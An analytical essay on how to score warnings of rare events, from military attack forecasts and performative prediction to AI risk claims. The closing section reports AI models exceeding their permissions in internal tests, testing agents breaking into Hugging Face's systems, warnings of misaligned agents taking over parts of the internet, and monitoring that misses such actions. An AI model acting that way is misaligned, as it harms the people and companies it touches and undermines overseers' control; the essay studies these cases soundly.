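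A single disastrous error hardly changes the average Brier score of a long record. If the Canadian analysts had made one more forecast, and it had given no chance to an attack that then happened, their average would have risen only from 0.074 to about 0.075. Tetlock and Mellers remark that an analyst whose only error was to miss the Third World War should not expect public acclaim. Because the Brier score gives equal weight to a missed war and a wrong forecast about a minor election, a service should score warnings of attack separately from its other forecasts.

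### Grading a single warning

With so few attacks to score, reviewers can learn more by examining each one in detail. Ikani proposes separate grades for the analysis of the threat, the communication of the warning and its reception by decision-makers. The five possible grades are full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

One of Ikani's test cases is the European Union's warning process before Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014:

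| Part of the process | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | EU officials in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU, but the EU depended on its members for intelligence | Moderate success or failure |
| Communication | Warnings reached the EU's foreign ministers, but explicit reports of troop movements came only in January and February 2014 | Near success |
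| Reception | Other officials dismissed the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers' warnings as the views of "Russia hawks", and several governments had energy interests in Russia | Significant failure |

The separate grades are more useful than calling the whole episode an intelligence failure. An inquiry that used that label might have reorganised the analysts, even though the main problem was that governments did not believe the warnings they received.

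The grade for reception is less certain. Ikani attributes the disbelief partly to a cry-wolf effect, but does not count how often the hawks had warned of Russian action that never came. If they had done so every year for a decade, it was reasonable to discount their warnings somewhat. Only 14 per cent of 905 international-relations scholars polled on the eve of the intervention thought an annexation likely, so governments were not alone in doubting it. Even an unlikely annexation might have justified some precautions, and whether the governments failed depends on how burdensome those precautions would have been.

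All three of Ikani's detailed cases concern events that happened. Nobody could grade the analysis of Iraq's intentions in October 1994 as confidently, because it is still unclear whether Iraq meant to attack. The method works best for finding where a particular warning failed. It cannot show how often a service raises false alarms, or which of two services is better.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

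Suppose one service warns of 80 per cent of attacks and another of 60 per cent, with the same false-alarm rate. If each faces five attacks, the weaker service will warn of at least as many as the stronger one about 36 per cent of the time. A test with the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none) would need about 80 attacks for each service. At five attacks in 1,000 weeks, that would take about 300 years. If both services watched the same border, and the weaker one never caught an attack that the stronger one missed, the test would need about 40 attacks, which would take about 150 years.

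Collecting more forecasts about the same events does not solve the problem. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, but these covered only 199 events. Some forecasters were consistently better than others. If every event had been an attack as rare as those in the border example, only about one of the 199 would have happened.

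Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. In the reports that Lehner and colleagues scored, readers judged 15 events about 60 per cent likely, and seven happened instead of the expected nine. Even with perfect calibration, seven or fewer would happen about one time in five.

Pooling many borders would help. A hundred borders, each with a 5 per cent chance of attack every year, would produce 80 attacks in about 16 years. But some borders are much easier to watch than others, so the comparison would be fair only if both services covered the same ones.

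Differences in false alarms show up much sooner, because quiet weeks are common. If one service raises false alarms in 5 per cent of quiet weeks and another in 10 per cent, about 430 quiet weeks for each, or just over eight years, would be enough to tell them apart. It would take longer in practice, because a warning often lasts several weeks. A government will therefore learn which service raises more false alarms long before it learns which misses more attacks, and may choose the one with fewer false alarms for that reason alone.

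A service can get useful results sooner by also scoring forecasts of the steps that come before an attack, such as a call-up of reservists or the arrival of field hospitals at the border. These steps happen more often than attacks, and outsiders can usually confirm them. The scores would show whether analysts can recognise an army's preparations, which Grabo considered the most reliable judgment they make, but not whether they can tell a bluff from a real plan.

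## Scoring warnings that change what happens

Even a long and complete record can make the worse of two services look better if their warnings affect whether attacks happen. Suppose two services each issue ten alerts, and four of each service's alerts concern an enemy that has planned an attack. One service warns early enough for its government to move troops, and two of the four enemies call off their attacks, so two of its ten alerts come true. The other warns too late to deter anyone, so all four attacks happen and four of its ten alerts come true.

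The late service scores better than the other, even though its country suffered twice as many attacks. Both services warned of every attack that happened, but the late service's false-alarm ratio is 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the other. If each had put the probability of attack at 70 per cent in every alert, the late service would also have the better Brier score, at 0.33 compared with 0.41.

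Preventing an attack worsens the Brier score only when the stated probability, *q*, is above 50 per cent, because it changes the penalty from (1 − *q*)² to *q*². If both services had said 40 per cent, the early one would have scored better than the late one, with 0.20 against 0.24. Even then, the late service would have looked perfectly calibrated, and the early one would have seemed to exaggerate the danger twofold.

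Doctors face the same problem with models that predict which patients will do badly. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when doctors who had treated nobody start treating the patients at highest risk. The model becomes worse at telling apart patients who do well and badly if the treatment works, and can appear to improve if the treatment does harm. They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either the doctors' decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. The late service would fit this description if it had said 40 per cent. But the proofs cover a simplified case with two kinds of patient, and a falling score can also mean that a service is getting worse.

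### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

Researchers in machine learning use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong. Most warnings of attack resemble the disease forecast, although some alarm the enemy into striking.

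Suppose an intelligence service publishes a probability of attack, *q*, and the actual chance of attack is then 0.6 − 0.5*q*. A higher published figure leads to a stronger response, which deters more attackers.

| Published probability | Resulting chance of attack | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24000 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.23875 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30000 |

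A self-consistent forecast is one that is still right after publication. Here *q* must equal 0.6 − 0.5*q*, which gives 40 per cent. But the expected Brier score is

(0.6 − 0.5*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (0.4 + 0.5*q*)*q*² = 0.6 − 1.7*q* + 2*q*²,

which is lowest, and so best, when *q* is 1.7/4, or 42.5 per cent. That forecast is 3.75 percentage points too high. However, publishing it moves the chance of attack further from 50 per cent, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the inaccuracy costs.

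In this example the gain is tiny and the exaggeration makes the country slightly safer. In a more dangerous crisis, a service could improve its score by understating the danger. If the chance of attack were 0.9 − 0.5*q*, the self-consistent forecast would be 60 per cent, but the best-scoring one would be 57.5 per cent. Issuing the lower forecast would raise the chance of attack from 60 to 61.25 per cent.

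The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that when forecasts cannot affect the outcome, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts can affect the outcome, every such rule has cases where the only self-consistent forecast, meaning the only one that is still accurate after it has influenced events, does not score best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, that forecast almost never scores best.

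They also found limits on the error. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the published and the resulting probability can't exceed the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the published probability's distance from 50 per cent. In the example this is 0.5 × 7.5, or 3.75 points, which equals the gap above. A specially designed rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67 per cent and a few cents near 50. No proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap for a forecast with three or more outcomes, such as attacking now, postponing and giving up.

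Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common in their simulations. But the simulations of yes-or-no events covered only forecasts that make themselves more likely to come true, so they do not show how large the errors would be for warnings that prevent attacks.

A service could avoid the incentive to steer events by repeatedly adjusting its forecasts to the latest results. If it began by forecasting 60 per cent in the example, attacks would follow 30 per cent of the time. Publishing 30 would bring the chance of attack to 45 per cent, then publishing 45 would bring it to 37.5, and the forecasts would approach 40. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining converges if forecasts influence outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error is suitable. For surprise attacks, though, measuring the attack rate at each step could take centuries.

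There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose Marland's cabinet mobilises whenever the published probability is 30 per cent or more, and mobilising cuts the chance of attack from 40 to 10 per cent. Any forecast below 30 per cent will then be too low, and any other forecast will be too high.

In other crises, where a warning could frighten Toria into attacking, a low and a high forecast might each prove right if issued, and the forecaster would in effect be choosing between peace and war. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) suggests reporting a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance, so that the forecaster has nothing to choose. This would not settle how to score the answer, since it is hard to design a proper scoring rule for sets.

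A self-consistent forecast is not necessarily useful either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events and still make forecasts that no practical test could distinguish from the true outcomes, then examines whether they are valuable. The early service could have become calibrated by forecasting 20 per cent, which would have allowed for the success of its own warnings. But it would have been just as useful to its country only if leaders had still responded to that figure.

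### Forecasts for each possible response

Marland's service can avoid the problem of the 30 per cent threshold by giving two forecasts, a 40 per cent chance of attack if the cabinet does not mobilise and a 10 per cent chance if it does. Both can be right whatever the cabinet decides. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that this works if the forecast affects the event only through the stated response. If Toria might also back down after reading the forecast in a newspaper, the service needs separate figures for a secret and a published warning.

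Scoring the pair of forecasts is harder. Suppose that mobilising costs 20 and an attack costs 100, whether or not the cabinet has mobilised. On the service's figures, mobilising reduces the expected loss from an attack by 30, which is more than it costs, so the cabinet mobilises, and no attack comes. The 10 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.1², or 0.01. If an attack had come, the score would have been 0.9², or 0.81. The 40 per cent forecast gets no score, because nobody can observe what Toria would have done if the cabinet had not mobilised.

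Yet the cabinet's decision depended on the 40 per cent forecast, the risk of attack if it did not mobilise. If the service had put that risk at 25 per cent, mobilising would have seemed to reduce it by only 15 percentage points, and the cabinet would not have mobilised. If the service had put it at 90 per cent, the cabinet would have mobilised and the service would still have scored 0.01. After 100 such mobilisations and ten attacks, the record would support the 10 per cent forecast for mobilising but leave the forecast for not mobilising untested. A service that favours mobilisation can therefore exaggerate the danger of inaction without worsening its score.

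A service scored on its forecasts can also steer leaders towards whichever option makes events easier to predict. Suppose that the true chance of attack is 90 per cent without mobilisation and 50 per cent with it. Honest forecasts would lead the cabinet to mobilise, and the service's expected Brier score would be 0.25. If the service claimed that the chance was 90 per cent either way, the cabinet would see no point in mobilising, and the expected score would improve to 0.09. War would probably follow, and the false claim about mobilisation would never be tested. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and prove that ordinary scores cannot in general prevent this.

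There are several ways to repair the incentive:

- **Choosing at random.** *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes decision-makers who give every option some chance and weight the scores to compensate. If Marland left itself unmobilised in one crisis in 20, the score for that branch would count 20 times over. But no cabinet would leave its country exposed by lottery, and 20 crises might take a century.
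- **Rewarding the result.** If the service's score is the country's gain or loss, it has no reason to mislead the cabinet. With an alert costing 1 and attacks costing 50 even after a warning, the early service's ten alerts would end in a total loss of 110 and the late one's in 210, which is the right order. This requires agreement on what a war costs, and one unlucky war would swamp decades of good work. Many wrong forecasts that lead to the same decision also score equally well. Boeken and colleagues would add a small bonus for accuracy, too small to be worth changing the decision for.
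- **Making forecasters compete.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores each forecaster relative to the others. Steering leaders towards a predictable option then gains nothing, because it helps rivals equally. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, whereas intelligence agencies have different sources. Agencies that agree on a forecast beforehand would also defeat the purpose.
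- **Scoring only the calibration error.** Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this from several outcomes under the same response. In the earlier example, 40 per cent would then score a perfect zero and 42.5 per cent would be penalised by about 0.0014. The method needs at least two outcomes for each response, and it would take about 1,300 comparable crises to detect an error of 3.75 points reliably.

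The United States has a large record of conditional forecasts from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 published rounds of projections, each with four scenarios for factors such as vaccination and new variants. Only 31 per cent of the scenario-weeks could be used to test the projections, because in the rest actual conditions differed too much from the scenario. In the weeks that could be used, intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained about 80 per cent.

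In 18 of 42 comparisons, the COVID-19 projections from the most realistic scenarios were not the most accurate, so some of those from less realistic scenarios had been right for the wrong reasons. Some of the least accurate projections still gave an important warning that the Delta variant would bring a resurgence. This evaluation used weekly figures for cases, hospital admissions and deaths across the country, whereas reviewers of war warnings would have far fewer outcomes to work with.

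### Sealed forecasts

A forecast that nobody sees can't change the outcome, so *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes hiding answers at random and scoring only the hidden ones, for AI systems that only answer questions. In a toy experiment, a system predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a hidden forecast of 6 was exactly right, publishing it would have produced a profit of 7.8.

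In intelligence, the equivalent would be a forecast of what an enemy will do if the government receives no warning. Heitzig objects that such a forecast stops describing the actual situation as soon as somebody reads it. The objection is a good one for a commander who wants to know how likely an attack is once the army has mobilised. It matters less to a cabinet deciding whether to mobilise, because the cost-loss rule needs the probability of attack if the government does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to become self-negating.

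Hiding forecasts so that they can be scored would leave leaders without some warnings. If the border service hid one weekly forecast in 20, and attacks came in five weeks out of 1,000, a hidden forecast would coincide with an attack about once every 77 years, and that attack would catch the country unprepared. Hiding one analyst's forecast while a colleague warns the cabinet doesn't solve the scoring problem, because the colleague's warning can still prevent the attack.

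Analysts must also write their forecasts before anyone chooses which ones to hide, or they will take care only over the ones that count. A service that expects a disaster will be tempted to leak the hidden forecast, and it would be right to do so. Sealing therefore works better for questions where withholding the answer does little harm, such as whether Toria will recall its ambassador.

### Comparison with unwarned cases

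Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a medical model by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare. This measures the benefit of the forecasts without asking whether they came true. No government would agree to such a trial for warnings of invasion. One might agree to it for minor alerts that go to hundreds of companies or police forces, if briefly delaying the alerts for some of them did little harm.

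Unless the crises that receive warnings are chosen at random, those without warnings were probably safer from the start. Suppose a service warns in 20 crises, ten of which would otherwise have led to an attack, and the warnings prevent five of those attacks. It gives no warning in 80 calmer crises, and four of them lead to an attack. Attacks then follow 25 per cent of the warned crises and 5 per cent of the others, so the warnings appear to cause attacks.

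Reviewers can reduce this bias by comparing crises with similar troop movements, including some that fell just short of the warning threshold. But a service that picks the comparison cases itself can choose unusually violent ones. Even with fair matching, reviewers would need about 80 warned and 80 unwarned crises to show reliably that warnings had cut the chance of attack from 40 to 20 per cent. Comparing the years before and after a service began issuing warnings is simpler, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain any difference.

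Simulations can provide the missing comparison. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes pilot tests in which researchers ran a simulated world with and without an intervention, such as a change of government or extra money in the treasury, and could check forecasts against both versions. A war game could run the same crisis with and without a mobilisation. However, a good score would show that analysts understood the game, which might not behave like Toria. Analysts could also learn to exploit the game's rules.

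### Preparations and expert judgment

Reviewers could instead ask whether each enemy was preparing an attack when the warning went out. By this measure, both services in the opening example would score four out of ten, since a cancelled plan counts the same as one that went ahead. Reviewers would need evidence of what the enemy was doing before the warning, because it may have changed its preparations in response. Satellite images may show where the troops were, but proving that the enemy intended to attack usually takes its own records.

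A service can improve this score by forecasting steps that armies also take for exercises. It may also control the evidence used to judge its forecasts, so outsiders should decide whether they came true. Even then, the record would be short because genuine plans to attack are rare.

Experts could also estimate what would have happened without each alert, using evidence that helps to separate deterrence from error. Suppose they conclude that each of the early service's eight quiet alerts had a 25 per cent chance of having prevented an attack, and that none of the late service's six quiet alerts prevented one. Adding the expected two prevented attacks to the two that happened gives the early service a score of four out of ten, the same as the late service.

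Nobody can check such estimates against an outcome, so the experts need another incentive to be careful. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews reciprocal scoring, which rewards one group for predicting another group's answers. In a test on questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the truth, and more accurate than people without such a reward. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters used the method to estimate how COVID-19 policies affected deaths.

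The method needs two groups that do not communicate. Each group may still predict that the other will repeat the conventional account of a famous crisis, and both will score well even if that account is wrong. Success on questions with known answers is also limited evidence that people can judge cancelled wars, because they get hardly any feedback on those judgments.

### Judging the decision on the evidence available

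A government can judge an alert without knowing whether it prevented anything. If the evidence supported a 40 per cent chance of attack and the response would have been worthwhile at only 2 per cent, the alert was right even if the enemy was bluffing. Reviewers can work from the record made at the time, as they would for a quiet period. This method suits rare events because reviewers can judge every alert, whether or not an attack followed.

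A review cannot show whether 40 per cent was the right number. If the service and the reviewers share a mistaken belief about the enemy, the reviewers will approve bad decisions based on it. The service can also select what goes into the file, so reviewers should be able to search the original reports. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Alan Chan, 2022) includes audits in a mathematical model of forecasters who can influence events, and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages them from manipulating the outcome.

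Such a review could identify the better service in the opening example. Suppose both services had photographs of enemy field hospitals three weeks before the planned attacks. The early service warned two days later, while the late one waited 18 days. Reviewers can compare those delays without deciding whether the alerts deterred anyone. A service could shorten its delays by warning about every field hospital, so reviewers should also check how it handled similar photographs when the evidence as a whole did not justify an alert.

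## Issuing and judging warnings about AI

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), their employees and outside researchers also issue warnings that may come to nothing. Some say that a particular model (a trained system, such as those behind ChatGPT) has a dangerous ability. Others say that a harm could occur by some date, or put a probability on a catastrophe. The way to check a warning depends on what it claims:

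| Claim | Example from 2026 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous capability | A new model can break into well-protected computer systems by itself | Test the model |
| A harm will occur by a date | AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year | Wait for the date, allowing for anything people did to prevent the harm |
| AI could cause a catastrophe, with some probability | There is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade | Score the same person's forecasts of smaller events |

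An agent here is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one.

### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

It is easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it does not. A model that fails a test might pass with better instructions, more time or extra tools, so OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some developers therefore use precautionary classification, treating a model as dangerous because they cannot rule the danger out.

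OpenAI took an early precaution of this sort in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the largest that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, or nine months may have been too short for misuse to develop. The delay had few drawbacks, but the episode is a poor guide to what precautions to take with current models, which are much more powerful.

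By 2025 OpenAI had a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, with danger levels called High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying that it was the first model the company had classified this way.

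The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

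OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10 per cent, and tests can detect only a rise of 50 per cent or more. A developer who compared each model only with the one before would never raise an alarm, although after five releases the chance would have risen by 61 per cent. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. But a developer could use the same argument to justify the classification for every later model, and OpenAI did extend it to GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. As with an undated warning of attack, the developer should state in advance which results would end the classification.

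*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The cost-loss rule compares the probability of harm with the cost of preventing it, so acting on a small risk of a disease outbreak is easy to defend if the safeguards are cheap. But "cannot rule out" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and a government deciding whether to take its own, more expensive measures needs to know which the developer means.

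### What a laboratory trial shows about the biology warnings

Seven months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance on separate tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

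Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is only weak evidence that the models gave beginners no real help, because the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the group without AI to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Someone who had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the models doubled a beginner's odds should have lowered that to about 22 per cent after learning only that the result was not statistically significant.

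Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely for the people and models in the trial, but it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

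The trial therefore does not show that OpenAI's warning of July 2025 was a false alarm. OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the danger, and neither could the trial. No one had the trial's result when OpenAI made its decision. The trial's list of models includes o3 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, but not ChatGPT agent. The trial also excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it did not test the graduate students whom OpenAI's experts expected to benefit especially.

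The trial is more damaging to warnings based on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Anyone who had assumed a similar gain in laboratory work would have greatly overestimated the danger. Earlier studies also disagreed with each other. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists two studies from 2024 that found no significant benefit and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by about 2.5.

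A reassuring result can also go out of date. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 6 November 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models did better. If bad advice contributed to the beginners' failures, newer models may have removed part of the problem. Beginners would still lack practical skill, and better advice would help little if that was the only reason they failed, so only another laboratory trial can show how much the better advice matters.

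### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the rest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

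Twenty-five days later it did, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

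This is how a preliminary warning should develop. OpenAI said what it did not yet know, took measures it could reverse, collected more evidence and replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite claim. Judged by OpenAI's own evidence, the August warning was correct. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided whether the model had met its definition, so its verdict is weaker evidence than a verdict from outside testers with the same access.

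The designation seems correct, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned that the new safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Such errors are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 tasks in every million are malicious, and the safeguards stop 95 of them but also stop 0.5 per cent of legitimate tasks. About 5,000 legitimate tasks will be stopped, so 98 per cent of the alarms will be false. Asking a user to confirm an action disrupts legitimate work far less than ending the task, which is a reason to grade the response, as a government would grade its alerts. OpenAI planned to ask for confirmation in ChatGPT, but to stop flagged tasks outright for customers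 who connect their own software to the model.

### Forecasts with dates

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports Amodei's warning that a more capable group of misaligned agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

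The warning's period runs to September 2027, so it is too early to call it a false alarm. Even then it will be hard to score, because "could" may mean only that such an attack will be possible, which a year without one would not disprove. A scorable version might give a 20 per cent chance that, before 12 September 2027, AI agents will control at least a million computers for a week without their owners' permission. Amodei also wanted his readers to prevent the attack, so he would ideally give two figures, one if development continues at the same pace and another if it slows.

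Several specialists dismissed the forecast. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article, quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who called it absurd to think that the whole internet is vulnerable. Marcus cited a British government institute's finding that Anthropic's model Mythos, acting by itself, could attack only small, weakly defended systems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, argued that the internet is too varied for one network of hijacked computers to survive everywhere, and that it can route traffic around damage. These are good reasons to doubt that agents could take over everything, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could carry out a very expensive attack on part of the internet. OpenAI's results for Astra also suggest that a finding about Mythos may not hold for newer models.

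A year without such an attack would count against Amodei, and the higher the probability he had in mind, the more it would count. Suppose he put the chance at 40 per cent, Marcus put it at 2 per cent, and a reader trusted them equally. After that year, the reader's trust in Amodei's estimate should fall from 50 to 38 per cent. If Amodei had meant only 10 per cent, it should fall to 48 per cent.

Longer-range forecasts usually come as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. These medians change, as Hitler's invasion dates did. When the scenario *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median for AI that matches human experts at about 2028. By the end of that year, he had moved it to around 2030. People who remembered only the earlier date could take this as another failed prophecy.

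The median date in a forecast can move later without anyone having made a mistake. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the median is always about six and a half years away. It would be 2033 in a forecast made in 2026 and, if the event had not happened by 2030, 2037 in a forecast made then, even though the forecaster's view of the yearly risk had not changed. Forecasters can make this much easier to see by publishing the whole range of dates, with a probability for each.

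The comparison with a postponed attack has limits. Hitler could change his dates at will, but nobody chooses when AI will reach a given level of ability, and a forecaster's median changes because the forecaster's beliefs have changed. Medians can also move earlier. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked the question again in 2023, the answer was 2047. After an enemy postponed an attack, an intelligence service would usually still see the same divisions at the border, whereas slow progress in AI can be a real reason to expect the danger later.

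Grabo's advice to watch preparations and distrust dates still applies. It is easier to establish whether AI agents can break into a well-protected system, or work for days without help, than to establish the year in which they will cause a disaster.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. People in the field call such figures P(doom). Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the usual way to test a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, does not work if the forecast is that everyone will die.

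Waiting to see what happens would also favour low forecasts whatever the true risk, because a forecast of extinction could be scored only if extinction did not happen. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 10 per cent would then get 0.01 and a forecast of 1 per cent would get 0.0001. Yet a decade without extinction would be very weak evidence that the lower forecast was better. A reader who had trusted both equally should still give the higher one a 48 per cent chance of being the better forecast.

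Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that such claims are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. She is right that no experiment can show whether 10 per cent was the correct figure. But that does not make the risk small, and a government still has to estimate it, because a decision to take no precautions also relies on an estimate.

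A better approach is to ask the same forecasters about events that someone could observe. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Suppose one person who fears extinction gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI accident will kill a thousand people by 2030, and a sceptic gives 10 per cent. If no such accident happens, a reader who trusted them equally should lower their trust in the first person from 50 to 31 per cent. If one does happen, the reader should raise it to 86 per cent. This would test the forecasters' judgment much sooner, though someone could be right about accidents and wrong about extinction, because the causes may differ.

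The project's AI forecasting systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. This contradicts Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, since killing everyone would include killing a billion. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems forecast such events well, so their figures do not refute his. Either estimate could justify better security at AI companies, but the case for halting development might depend on which is closer to the truth.

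### Estimating the harm that a withheld model would have done

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. If no disaster follows, OpenAI may say it prevented one, and critics may say there was no danger.

As with an alert that might have deterred an attack, the decision prevented harm only if the model would have exceeded its permissions in ordinary use as well as in tests, the safeguards would have missed it, and the action would have done damage that would not have happened anyway. Suppose that users would have given the model a million tasks a day, and that it would have exceeded its permissions in one of every 100,000. If monitoring missed one in 20 of these actions, and one in 100 of the missed actions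 caused serious damage, there would be a serious incident about every 200 days. Delaying the release by 100 days would then avoid about half an incident on average, or five if monitoring missed half of the actions.

Some of that harm may happen anyway. Users who cannot get GPT-6.1 will use GPT-6 Astra or a competitor's model, which will also make mistakes. Shelving a public release also does not reduce the risks of using a model inside the company. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can take harmful actions during development as well as after release.

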